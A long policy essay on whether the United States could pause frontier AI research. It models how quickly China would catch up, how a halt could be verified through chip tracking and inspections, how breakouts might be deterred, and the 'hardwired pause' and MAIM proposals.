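Suppose the leader is six months ahead and halves its speed. A follower that works independently and continues at the leader's original speed gains half a month each month, so it catches up in 12 months.

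Now suppose half of the follower's speed comes from following the leader. When the leader slows to half speed, the follower's own work still contributes 0.5, but the part that comes from following falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Its total speed is 0.75, so the gap closes by only a quarter of a month each month, and catching up takes 24 months.

Suppose the lead is *L* months, the leader slows to a fraction *s* of its old speed, and a fraction *f* of the follower's speed depends on the leader's progress. The follower then catches up after *L*/((1 − *f*)(1 − *s*)) months.

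| Leader's new speed | Independent follower catches up in | Follower that owes half its speed catches up in |
|---|---|---|
| Three quarters | 24 months | 48 months |
| Half | 12 months | 24 months |
| Zero | 6 months | 12 months |

If talks last 30 months, as they did for SALT I, a leader could continue at 80 percent of its old speed and barely stay ahead until the end, provided the follower's progress doesn't depend on the leader's. The leader would have six more months for safety work than at full speed. If the follower owed half its speed to the leader, the leader could slow to 60 percent and gain 12 months. Amodei's limit, a delay no longer than the lead, is therefore correct only for an independent follower. If the follower owes a fraction *f* of its speed to the leader, a leader with a lead of *L* can delay by up to *L*/(1 − *f*). With a seven-month lead and *f* = 0.5, the limit is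 14 months.

Distillation makes less difference to this limit than one might expect. If ChinaTalk's figures are right, American companies that stopped Chinese companies from following them at all would eventually lead by 13 or 14 months. But an American slowdown would then no longer hold China back, so the American companies could still delay by only 13 or 14 months. Anthropic says its new defences, which include hiding its models' full reasoning, may have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, but Chinese companies can still get access through resellers and learn from the code the models write.

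The example probably makes a complete stop look better than it would be. A follower six months behind still has six months of finished American work to copy, so it may barely slow down until it has nearly caught up. The true figure for a dependent follower in the bottom row of the table could therefore be closer to six months than to 12.

### When is a lead large enough?

How much of this matters depends on how long safety research takes. If Amodei is right that a year or two would be enough, the United States might gain the first of those years by itself. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any plausible American lead. His organisation, the AI Futures Project, would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious,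 and then try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race whatever the danger, American companies would resume, but only as fast as they needed to avoid losing.

Lifland accepts that his pause uses up part of the lead. In the example, a leader whose follower depends on it would lose between one and a half and three months of its lead by stopping for three months. The United States could absorb that loss once, but not every time talks stalled.

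Qian objects that nobody in Washington could tell her how large the lead would have to be. On a recent visit, several people told her that the United States should get further ahead so that it could be more comfortable with slowing down. From the policies they supported, she concluded that their answer was "the larger, the better". David Sacks has said that the United States is only six to nine months ahead, "so really, every month counts".

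Qian attributes this partly to the habit of treating every Chinese strength as a lead in AI. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but industry uses almost two thirds of it, and Chinese AI companies are short of advanced chips. People also point to prominent researchers who have moved back to China, but of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Qian expects "get ahead first" to become a permanent argument against slowing down unless Washington deals with the anxiety behind such claims.

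The argument is older than the present lead. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. This supports Qian's suspicion, though the argument could still be true even if it suits the companies making it.

Someone who wants a larger lead before stopping could answer her by saying how much delay it should provide. If a follower gets half its speed from the leader, a country that stops with a six-month lead has a year before the follower catches up. The United States seems to have that lead. To have five years, it would need a lead of 30 months, more than twice the largest gap Epoch has recorded. More chip controls could make a difference if the intended delay is between those two, such as 18 months. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in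 *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, recommend extending the lead both to gain time for managing risks and to strengthen the American position in negotiations. Chip controls would extend it without the risks of faster research, though Bauschard warns that a very large lead could provoke Beijing to act before the lead became permanent.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, attacks the "Regulation Sacrifice", his name for the stronger position that a country should give up safety rules to win the race. He says this position assumes that extra speed produces a lasting lead, that regulation seriously slows innovation, and that getting ahead without safeguards makes a country safer.

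He disputes the first assumption by citing a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese models from 9 percent to 2 percent in 13 months. That figure has the same weakness as Bloomberg's, and Epoch's record suggests he is only half right. Chinese developers soon match each American model, but the United States has stayed ahead since 2023 by producing new ones. A supporter of full speed would say the United States mustn't stop because its lead depends on those new models.

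On innovation, Abiri argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, though he notes that much of the research on this concerns environmental regulation. Parrack makes a related point with more recent examples from OpenAI, which has lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. A steadier pace might therefore not slow progress much overall. This is a good argument for careful work, but it cannot apply to a moratorium, which slows research on purpose.

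Abiri's argument about security is stronger. Because AI spreads quickly, he says, a country that removes its safeguards gives its adversaries better tools for information warfare and puts biological weapons within reach of more people. In the long run, the country may build systems that nobody can control. These harms don't depend on which country is ahead, so a larger lead doesn't remove them.

A country that lost its lead in models could still benefit from having more computing power. Parrack says that with nine times the computing power, the United States could run about nine times as many AI systems as China even if both countries had equally good ones. He estimates that a leading American company could also do research about 1.9 times as fast as its Chinese counterpart from the same starting point. At that rate, a country that had stopped until its rival drew level could regain a six-month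 lead in about seven months, provided that it had kept buying chips and its rival didn't follow. This is a best case, since the rival would have strong reasons to follow.

### Why a halt might cost more than the estimates suggest

The estimates of the lead cover only models that outsiders can test, so a Chinese military project could be ahead of those models without anyone outside China knowing. It would need chips, and only about 10 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to China, compared with 72 percent to the United States, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. But Beijing could combine the chips of several companies, which would be harder for Washington to do. If Parrack is right that leading American companies have 3.5 times the computing power of leading Chinese ones, a project that pooled the chips of four such Chinese companies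 would have more than any one American company.

Theft is a more immediate danger. Parrack warns that a thief who copied a leading company's model weights could erase most of the American lead overnight. A stolen model goes out of date within months while research continues, but during a halt it would remain as good as anything the victim had, and the thief could start improving it. A halt would give security teams time to catch up, which is one of Parrack's reasons for slowing down, but a government that stopped before its laboratories were secure would take a large risk.

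China could also spend more on original research if its companies had nothing new to copy from American ones, which they now follow because it is cheap. If China now owes half its speed to the United States but could reduce that to a quarter, a lead of seven months would allow a delay of about nine months instead of 14. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy that already combines following in AI with a serious effort to catch up in chip production. DeepSeek is moving its software to Huawei's chips. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for at least the next few years, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented, but it finds that the specifications of Chinese hardware are catching up.

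All these calculations also assume that computing power and time will yield as much progress as they have in the past. If automated research makes AI improve much faster, the first country to achieve this might gain more in six months than it used to gain in several years. A government that stopped just before that point would then risk far more than its present lead. It could reduce that risk by announcing that it would resume once Chinese models came within, say, three months of its own, but this would protect it only against progress it could detect.

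## Can a halt be checked before a treaty provides inspectors?

A government that halts dangerous capability research will want to know whether its rival has halted too. Until the two governments agree on inspections, each has to rely on what it can learn from outside the other's country. It has a good chance of noticing a training run as large as those that produced today's best models, but almost no chance of noticing a small experiment or a new algorithm.

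### What outsiders can see

AI chips are easiest to track when they are new. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of those chips, and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) think that, political obstacles aside, governments could track every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. *The Closing Window* (2026) also describes this as much easier than finding chips that companies have already sold.

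Epoch AI has used permits, company documents and satellite images to look for the chips already in use. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it located the data centres that house 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though it searched only for large sites. It traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners.

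These gaps are large compared with what a secret project would need. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, told Nautilus that OpenAI probably trained GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September, on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. A hundred thousand chips is about 9 percent of the 1.12 million in the Chinese group. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a paper from If Anyone Builds It written by advocates of a halt, argues that states could probably identify and monitor all the relevant sites. Intelligence agencies can certainly do better than Epoch, which works from public sources, but they would have to do much better to find and monitor every site.

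Satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, mainly by detecting their cooling equipment. They may miss smaller ones. A project with 100,000 chips in one place would stand out, but its owner could divide the chips among a dozen smaller sites. Training would probably be slower that way, though engineers are getting better at training one model across several data centres.

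Satellite images also show only the building, so the owner of a known data centre could claim that its chips were answering customers' questions when they were training a forbidden model.

Research on algorithms is even harder to detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes how a country could develop a forbidden method on a small secret cluster of chips and then use it for training on its large declared ones. Inspectors could use software to screen every request that people and AI agents make to the declared models. But running an existing model takes relatively few chips, so this screening would be of little use unless it covered nearly every cluster in the country. That is a serious problem for any limit on automated AI research, because existing models do much of that research.

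### Which checks are ready

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimated how long each verification method would take to develop. They assumed that a government trying to cheat would be willing to spend billions of dollars to deceive inspectors.

National intelligence agencies can check a halt now, without the rival's consent. Besides satellites, they can use informants, hacking and analysis of the power grid. They can also follow individual experts, since only hundreds to thousands can contribute to the most advanced AI models or chips. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and concluded that the United States was working on a bomb. A lack of publications would be less useful as a clue during an AI halt, because researchers who had really stopped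 would also have little to publish.

Counting chips requires access to data centres but no new technology. Each country would declare its data centres and register its chips. Inspectors would then check the serial numbers of a random sample and install cameras to make sure nobody moved the chips afterwards. Chips could eventually report their locations by answering signals from servers around the world, since the delay before each answer would show roughly how far away the chip was. Scher and Thiergart thought this would take two to four years, because a government could extract the secret key that identifies a chip and use it to make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

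Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are doing. The simplest way is to switch them off and monitor the power supply. Another is to divide them into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. Each group can still run a finished language model, but the groups cannot exchange data quickly enough to train a large new one together. Cameras and physical inspections could confirm the wiring without anyone reading the code. But the slow connections might prevent some permitted work with images and video, and a group of 128 chips could still run small experiments. Better methods of training across distant sites may also make the limit ineffective.

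More exact checks require the operator to show its code to someone, or to a machine that everyone trusts. An operator could record each training run in enough detail for inspectors to repeat parts of it in another data centre and see whether the results match. Inspectors could also measure the electricity that an approved task uses and return if the pattern changes. In the longer run, engineers could put each chip in a sealed box with a small computer that monitors its work and destroys the chip if someone tampers with it.

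| Method | Does it need the rival's consent? | Development time, estimated in November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites and other intelligence | No | Under a year |
| Chip registers and counts | Yes | Under a year |
| Chips that report their location | Yes | 2 to 4 years |
| Switching chips off | Yes | Under a year |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | Yes | Under a year |
| Comparing power use with approved work | Yes, with temporary access to code | Under 2 years |
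| Repeating parts of declared training runs | Yes, with access to code | 1 to 5 years |
| Sealed monitors that check a chip's work | Yes | 2 to 5 years |

Two years later, engineers were still developing tools to check what chips do, and Fithian expected the tools to take some time to become "really solid".

Scher and Thiergart also expect interviews and whistleblowers to be effective, and give no development time for them. An engineer can reveal a secret algorithm or a hidden cluster that no camera would show. Interviews need the rival's consent. Whistleblowers can come forward without it, but nobody can predict when they will. The Soviet biological weapons programme had run for more than 15 years before Pasechnik told Western governments about it.

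Inspectors would combine these methods by adding up the work they can confirm. If a country's chips can do *C* units of work in a given period and a forbidden training run needs *V*, inspectors have to account for more than 1 − *V*/*C* of the total to rule out the run. Suppose a country has a million chips, and the forbidden run needs 100,000 of them for five months. The run would use 500,000 of the 5 million chip-months available in that time, so inspectors have to account for more than 90 percent. If the country spreads the run over a year, they have to account for about 96 percent.

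Even honest records may leave a gap of that size. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run that officially needed 10 units of work may have used 15. Inspectors would have to decide whether the extra five were really repeats.

Governments can let inspectors in without a ratified treaty. Iran's 2013 interim nuclear deal allowed daily visits to the country's enrichment plants two months after the parties signed it. But the International Atomic Energy Agency already had trained inspectors who knew those plants, and no organisation has such inspectors for AI data centres.

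### Openness can make a country easier to attack

A government may refuse inspections even if it intends to comply with a halt. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman concluded that an arms control agreement requires each state to be open enough to prove that it isn't cheating, but that the same openness can help its rival attack it. If proving compliance takes more openness than a state can safely allow, the two sides cannot make a deal, even if both would prefer one to paying for more weapons.

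Coe and Vaynman found evidence of this problem among the great powers between the world wars, between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Cold War, and in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the United Nations inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. The United States and Britain had bombed Iraq a few weeks earlier.

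Inspecting a data centre carries similar risks. A visitor learns where the power lines and cooling plants are, which would help a saboteur or a missile planner. A chip count shows how strong the country is in AI. China, which has far fewer advanced chips than the United States, might worry, as Khrushchev did, that inspectors would discover its weakness.

Letting inspectors read code is the most dangerous form of access, because they may then be able to steal the model. Scher and Thiergart think a government might come to guard this information as closely as the locations of its nuclear weapons. They suggest neutral inspectors who live on site and have limited contact with their home countries, or a trusted data centre that reports only whether a declared training run was genuine. Both sides would have to believe that nobody had planted a hidden flaw in the data centre's equipment.

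The problem is less severe for simpler checks. Outsiders already know where many of the largest data centres are, so a visit to count their chips reveals relatively little. Nobody has to see a model to check that chips are off or that the connections between them are slow. These checks are therefore the most realistic for rivals that don't trust each other.

### Better algorithms make the limits go out of date

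Limits on computing power weaken as algorithms improve. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard had been halving about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months.

Suppose training a dangerous model now takes 100,000 H100 chips running for five months. After the computing work required had halved 3.3 times, it would take only 10,000 chips, about the number at which satellite detection becomes unreliable. At Ho's central estimate, that reduction would take about 27 months, slightly less than the SALT I negotiations, and the full range is 17 to 47 months. To rule out such a training run in a country with a million chips, inspectors would then have to account for 99 percent of the country's computing work over five months instead of 90 percent. Better chips would make the problem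 worse, because a 10-megawatt site could do more work.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to become unworkable before the other parts of verification do. Small sites look like ordinary buildings, which are far more numerous. They expect monitoring of declared chips and tracking of new ones to stay workable longer, although the cost would rise as more countries and companies became able to cheat. If governments tracked all new chips, a secret project could use only chips hidden before tracking began.

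Continuing the research during talks therefore makes a later agreement harder to check. It also worsens the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, because inspectors who have to rule out smaller violations need to see more. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) notes that governments may have to restrict progress in algorithms as well as computing power, but research on algorithms is the kind outsiders are least able to see.

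### Is a full stop easier to check than a speed limit?

A complete halt to large training runs is easier to check than a limit on their speed, because any large run would break the rule. In August 2026, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* called a temporary pause "relatively simple" to enforce on American companies. The US government could, for example, require them to use all their computing power to run existing models. It can legally demand records from these companies, but it has no such power in China.

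Cutting power to a data centre's chips is the most dependable form of halt between rivals. Koopmanschap and Barten describe it as the last resort if inspectors can't establish what the chips are doing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal for a halt led by the United States and China, would have operators switch off such chips and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off. This would be extremely expensive if the chips also ran services that hospitals, banks and other businesses depended on, so it suits an emergency or a few large sites better than a long halt.

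Checking a speed limit requires more information than checking a halt. On 30 November Amodei suggested that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. To check this, someone would need to know when the company finished the model and what its researchers did with it every day afterwards. Evaluators working inside an American company might find this out, but the Chinese government could not. A ceiling on the size of training runs would be easier to check, but companies could hide forbidden runs among the permitted ones.

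A halt on all dangerous capability research would be harder to check than a ceiling on large training runs, because it would include small experiments that nobody outside the laboratory could detect. Negotiators left underground nuclear tests out of the 1963 test ban for a similar reason. An interim halt would be more credible if it applied only to the largest training runs, but it would then allow some dangerous work to continue.

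### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper on a "hardwired pause", in which factories would stop making chips that can train new frontier models. They would instead make inference-only chips, which run finished models quickly but are practically useless for training. Operators would retire the old chips as the new ones came into service. People could keep using existing AI systems, and scientists could train models openly for declared research at a few internationally governed sites.

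The plan relies on the chip industry having few suppliers. ASML depends on a single German firm, Zeiss, for its mirrors, and each of ASML's most advanced machines takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes to ship. Fithian said China had come closest to building a complete supply chain of its own but was still some way off. A few governments could therefore block the supply of new training chips.

Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, who helped write the paper, claim in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA* (published in English by Mint) that such a pause could last a decade or more, depending partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, the computing needed for training would halve 15 times in ten years, and a run that now needs 100,000 chips would need about three. If it halved every 14 months, the run would need about 260.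 A pause would probably slow this progress a good deal, since researchers could no longer test new methods on large models, and the old trend may not have continued for a decade anyway. Still, a ten-year pause seems possible only if algorithms improve much more slowly than they have so far.

Counting existing chips is the more immediate difficulty. The authors accept that countries might not sustain the pause without a sufficiently complete count. Fithian thinks this is manageable because companies record such expensive equipment in their accounts and claim it on their taxes. Those records should help count an American company's chips, but they would be less useful for finding smuggled chips or chips that a government wants to hide. Fithian also points out that China has less total hardware than OpenAI, which would make it hard for China to conceal a project large enough to surpass the current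 frontier.

The new chips aren't ready either. Scher and Thiergart estimated that suitable inference-only chips would take one to four years to develop, and warned that engineers could probably adapt some existing inference chips for training without much effort. A chip with a single model permanently built in would be safer. According to the newsletter article *Hardwired*, the Toronto start-up Taalas had made one for Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, and claimed it was 74 times as fast as Nvidia's H200. Nobody had published an independent test, and the most advanced models are far larger.

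The hardwired pause could do little in the first years of an interim period, because factories would still be preparing the new chips while companies used the old ones. It also requires both governments to consent. Wesley Holliday, a philosopher at Berkeley, said the authors had studied only a plan in which the United States and China each want to pause if they can be sure the other is pausing. If Western governments stopped selling training chips to China without such an agreement, Beijing would see it as another export control.

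### Should the tools come first?

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked for help in building tools like these. In their letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, they ask the US government to support international work on technical and political ways to control the pace of automated AI development. The letter appeared on 28 July with 1,134 signatures, and the total later reached 1,386, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

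The letter says that society may need the option to buy time, but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. It does not call for a halt. In a personal comment, Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, wrote that people have to build the tools "before we need them". Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence, added that a bad implementation could make things worse.

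Others have supported the request. The Institute for Progress assessed the letter's claims and recommended that countries with national AI institutes cooperate on the technical capacity for verification. The United Nations advisory brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) had already suggested that a trusted verification system could be one of the most important ways to reduce the risks.

Past unverified halts give some reason to build verification tools before stopping. Without them, a government that stops may learn too late that its rival has carried on, and it may then refuse to stop again, as Kennedy did after 1961. But a company that wants to continue can sign a request for such tools without giving anything up, and the years spent building them could become an excuse for delaying a halt. If the more exact checks take another two years and task horizons keep doubling every four months,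 models will by then be able to complete tasks 64 times as long as they can today.

Lifland would have the United States pause first and negotiate afterwards. This plan puts the country at risk while it waits to see what China does, but it has a precedent in the nuclear test moratorium of 1958, which lasted almost three years without inspectors. The comparison is fair only for very large training runs, which may be about as hard to hide as a nuclear explosion was in the 1950s.

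Existing checks could support a short mutual halt on the largest training runs. Each country could name its biggest data centres and let the other count the chips and confirm that they were switched off or had only slow connections. Both could use satellites and informants to look for other large sites. A halt that lasted several years or also covered algorithms would need tools that engineers haven't finished. How good those tools must be depends on how much monitoring it takes to deter cheating.

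Some of the work can start before either government acts. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the letter and wrote that he would like companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily. For example, a company could test slow connections in one of its own data centres and publish how much they interfered with ordinary use. Tracking new chips is the most urgent task for governments, because inspectors will later have to search for every chip sold before tracking begins.

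## What would deter secret research during a halt, and for how long?

A country that has promised to halt research may continue in secret if it expects to gain a decisive advantage before its rival can react. A secret or sudden return to forbidden research is called a breakout. The rival can try to deter a breakout by threatening to resume its own research, which would restart the race, or to disable the cheat's project by sabotage or attack. Either response has to take effect within the response window, the time between the start of a breakout and the point at which its result becomes decisive.

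### How long a stopped leader stays ahead

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) modeled the threat to resume with two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower does its own research at speed *a*, which rises as it gets more chips and better models. It also learns from the leader, which closes a fixed share *δ* of the gap *G* between them each month. The follower's total speed is therefore *a* + *δG*.

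If the leader stops, the follower gains less and less from following, because there is less left to copy. If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed *a*, it catches up after ln(1 + *δG*/*a*)/*δ* months, where *G* is the initial gap and *δ* is the monthly rate at which following closes the remaining gap. For example, if *δ* is 13.4 percent and following at first contributes four times as much as the follower's own research, the follower catches up in ln(5)/0.134, or 12 months.

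If the same follower could no longer copy the leader once the leader stopped, it would need 30 months to catch up. Gan gets a much shorter time because the follower can keep copying what the leader has already built. A follower that got only half its speed from following the leader would catch up in a little over eight months.

In Gan's full model, where research accelerates as models improve, following accounts for 81 percent of the follower's initial progress. Nobody has measured that share. Gan calculated it as the share that would make the six-month lead consistent with the 12-month catch-up time, both of which come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project.

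### Why the window shrinks during a halt

Now suppose both countries halt. They stop building more capable models, so the gap between them stays the same, but they continue safety research and keep buying chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research speed grows with its square root. After one year of the halt, the follower could do its own research twice as fast as at the start, and after two years, four times as fast.

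A follower that broke out after two years would cover the same distance faster. In the simple formula, its own research would by then contribute as much as following, and the catch-up time would fall to ln(2)/0.134, or about 5.2 months. Gan's full calculation gives 5.74 months.

Inspectors therefore have to discover a breakout faster if it starts later in the halt. If they take ten months to discover one that starts on the first day, the leader can still resume while it is ahead. If the breakout starts a year in, the follower needs only 8.61 months to catch up, so discovering it after ten months would be too late.

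Gan assumes that the cheat secretly resumes its whole normal programme, which would be hard to hide. If it could use only a tenth of its chips, its own research would run at about 32 percent of normal speed. By the simple formula, it would catch up about 19.5 months after the halt began, instead of 12. So if inspectors can rule out large secret projects, the leader also has more time to respond to small ones.

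### How much monitoring deters a breakout

Gan gives each country a payoff for each outcome to find out when a country would gain by cheating. Survival is worth 1 and control of the technology is worth another 4, which the countries share equally unless one of them breaks out successfully. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both halt, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both race. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and waiting lowers it by 0.2.

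| Outcome for a country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It breaks out and the rival does not respond | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both halt | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both countries race. If inspectors discover a breakout in time and the other country resumes research, the cheating country gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. A 32 percent chance of discovery makes cheating no better than complying, because the expected value of cheating is then about 2.5 (0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2), the same as for complying.

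Inspectors need to reach that 32 percent chance of detection within the response window. If they detect a breakout at an average rate of *m* per month, their chance of finding it within *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). For a 32 percent chance, *mw* has to be at least 0.383, so halving the window doubles the detection rate they need.

Neither country will pay more for monitoring than it gains by avoiding a race, which is 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5. Gan sets the cost to each country at 27*m*, so *m* can be at most 0.0556. The shortest window the countries can afford to monitor is therefore 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months.

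| Month of the halt | Response window | Share of the gain from cooperating that monitoring uses up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 57% |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 67% |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 80% |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 97% |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 120% |

The window falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9 of the halt. Inspectors could still deter a breakout after that, but the countries would rather race than pay for them, so the halt would end. The SALT I talks took 30 months, and talks that long would outlast the halt by almost a year.

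The date moves a good deal when Gan changes the assumptions one at a time.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors check it | 25.5 |
| Resuming research takes one month | 14.8 |
| Resuming research takes two months | 10.9 |
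| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader could also break out faster as it gains chips | 12.4 |
| Following supplies 41 percent of the follower's initial progress instead of 81 | 2.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never holds |

Matched safety research makes the halt less dangerous, so both countries have more to lose by ending it. Gan's halt is due to last 36 months. After 31.8 months, too little time remains for the follower to catch up before the leader resumes on schedule. Plan A, another proposed pause, would last five years.

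The last two rows matter for relations between the United States and China. A follower that relies on its own research does not slow down as it approaches the leader, and it benefits fully from new chips. If China came to rely less on American work, as it might during a long halt, the United States would have less time to respond even if its lead stayed at six months. With equal computing power, the follower would catch up in 4.4 months. In that case, an agreement could begin only if monitoring were cheaper, such as half the cost in Gan's example.

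### Would the leader really resume?

The threat to resume works only if the leader would rather race than wait while the follower overtakes it. In the example it would, because its payoff is 1.0 from racing and 0.6 from waiting. But those payoffs are based on a 40 percent chance that a race ends in catastrophe. In the AI Futures Project scenario that Gan uses elsewhere in the paper, the chance is 80 percent, and a leader facing those odds would do better to let the follower win. The follower would know this, so no amount of monitoring could deter it.

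Safety research during the halt gradually makes a race less dangerous. In this version, the threat becomes believable after 6.1 months, and cooperation then holds only until month 10.4. If AI is much safer than the scenario assumes, the countries gain less from halting and are willing to pay less for inspectors. If racing carries a 28 percent risk, the agreement lasts only about three days at the original monitoring cost, or a little over five months at half that cost.

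A government that sincerely fears losing control of AI is therefore less believable when it threatens a full-speed race than one that mainly wants to win. The fearful government might do better to threaten something less dangerous, such as resuming research just fast enough to stay ahead or cutting off the cheating country's supply of chips.

### When only one country slows down

If the follower never agrees to halt, the leader can still slow down without losing first place, as long as its research moves at least as fast as the follower's. In Gan's model, keeping that pace takes less than 1 percent of the leader's computing power, compared with the 50 percent it uses to build capabilities at full speed. But a leader that does so little capability research has almost no time to respond if something changes. The follower also draws close to the leader and, because the follower takes no extra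 precautions, it may cause a catastrophe itself.

For the same reason, rules that make the leader's own AI safer can raise the risk to the world. Gan tested a ceiling on monthly risk and a rule that makes researchers work with an older model instead of the newest one. Amodei's suggested wait of 60 to 90 days resembles the second rule. If the leader were the only country building AI, the ceiling would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent, and the older-model rule would lower it to 68 percent. If the follower were racing, the ceiling would raise the global chance of catastrophe from 80 to 97 percent, and the older-model rule would raise it to 87 percent.

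Both rules slow the leader mostly near the end, when AI is most capable and most dangerous, so two very advanced programmes run side by side for longer. Spreading the delay over the whole period works better. If the leader puts 5 percent of its computing power into building capabilities and 25 percent into safety throughout, the global chance of catastrophe falls to 41 percent.

The increase depends on assuming that the first country to finish somehow removes the danger from the other's programme. If both programmes run to the end, the rules do little good but don't raise the chance of catastrophe, which is 99 percent with no rule, 99 percent with the ceiling and 97 percent with the older-model rule.

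A leader can also gain time by slowing the follower down. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader adds 2.9 months to the catch-up time. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, which is roughly what chip controls might do, adds 1.3 months. Protecting models from theft and copying may therefore help a country considering a halt more than further limits on chips would.

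### How far to trust the numbers

Gan presents the example as an illustration. No evidence supports the values of 1 for survival and 4 for control, and the catastrophe risks and the cost of monitoring are also assumptions. The dates are most useful for comparing policies. The finding that the window shrinks is more reliable than any of the dates, because it follows from the growth in chips regardless of the payoffs chosen. It also barely depends on how fast AI develops. When Gan doubles the time from automated programming to AI that surpasses human scientists, from 18 to 36 months, the last month of cooperation moves only from 18.9 to 19.1.

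Even where monitoring deters cheating in the model, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. To cut this to 10 percent at the start of the halt, the countries would need *m* to be about 0.19, more than three times the level they are willing to accept. A government that thinks a rival's successful breakout would end its independence will probably not tolerate a 68 percent chance of success if the rival cheats, even if a calculation shows that the rival has no reason to try.

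The monitoring cost also covers only resources and leaves out the security risks of openness that Coe and Vaynman describe. If governments weigh those risks too, cooperation ends sooner or never starts. The model also has no false alarms and compares single review dates without letting the countries renegotiate. Repeated renewals might make cooperation easier, because each country would have future benefits to lose.

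It is also uncertain whether a breakout would be decisive. Gan assumes that the leader loses its position as soon as the follower overtakes it. But in the same model, a leader that waits the full 36 months while the follower advances is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists, in month 39.6. If all that matters is who builds such AI first, the follower gains little by cheating.

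Even with enough monitoring, each country in the model does best to race if it expects the other to race, as in the assurance game. The model therefore does not predict that the countries will cooperate.

### The threat to disable a rival's project

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed a harsher deterrent with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They called it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers don't attack each other because both would be destroyed. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the reasoning in roughly these steps.

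1. A country that alone possessed superintelligence could dominate every other country, and might even disarm nuclear powers.
2. The likeliest way to get there is fully automated AI research, which could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one and could also end with nobody in control.
3. Other countries therefore have reason to fear such a project whether it succeeds or fails, and they can't rely on promises about how its owner will use it.
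4. They are able to disrupt it, because its data centres are too large and hot to hide underground easily, its security is poor and its chips come from a fragile supply chain.
5. A government that expects its rivals to do this will not make an open bid for dominance.

The threatened measures escalate from covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run, to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres and finally threats against other targets. The proposal also calls for governments to explain these steps to one another in advance, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see more of what happens inside them.

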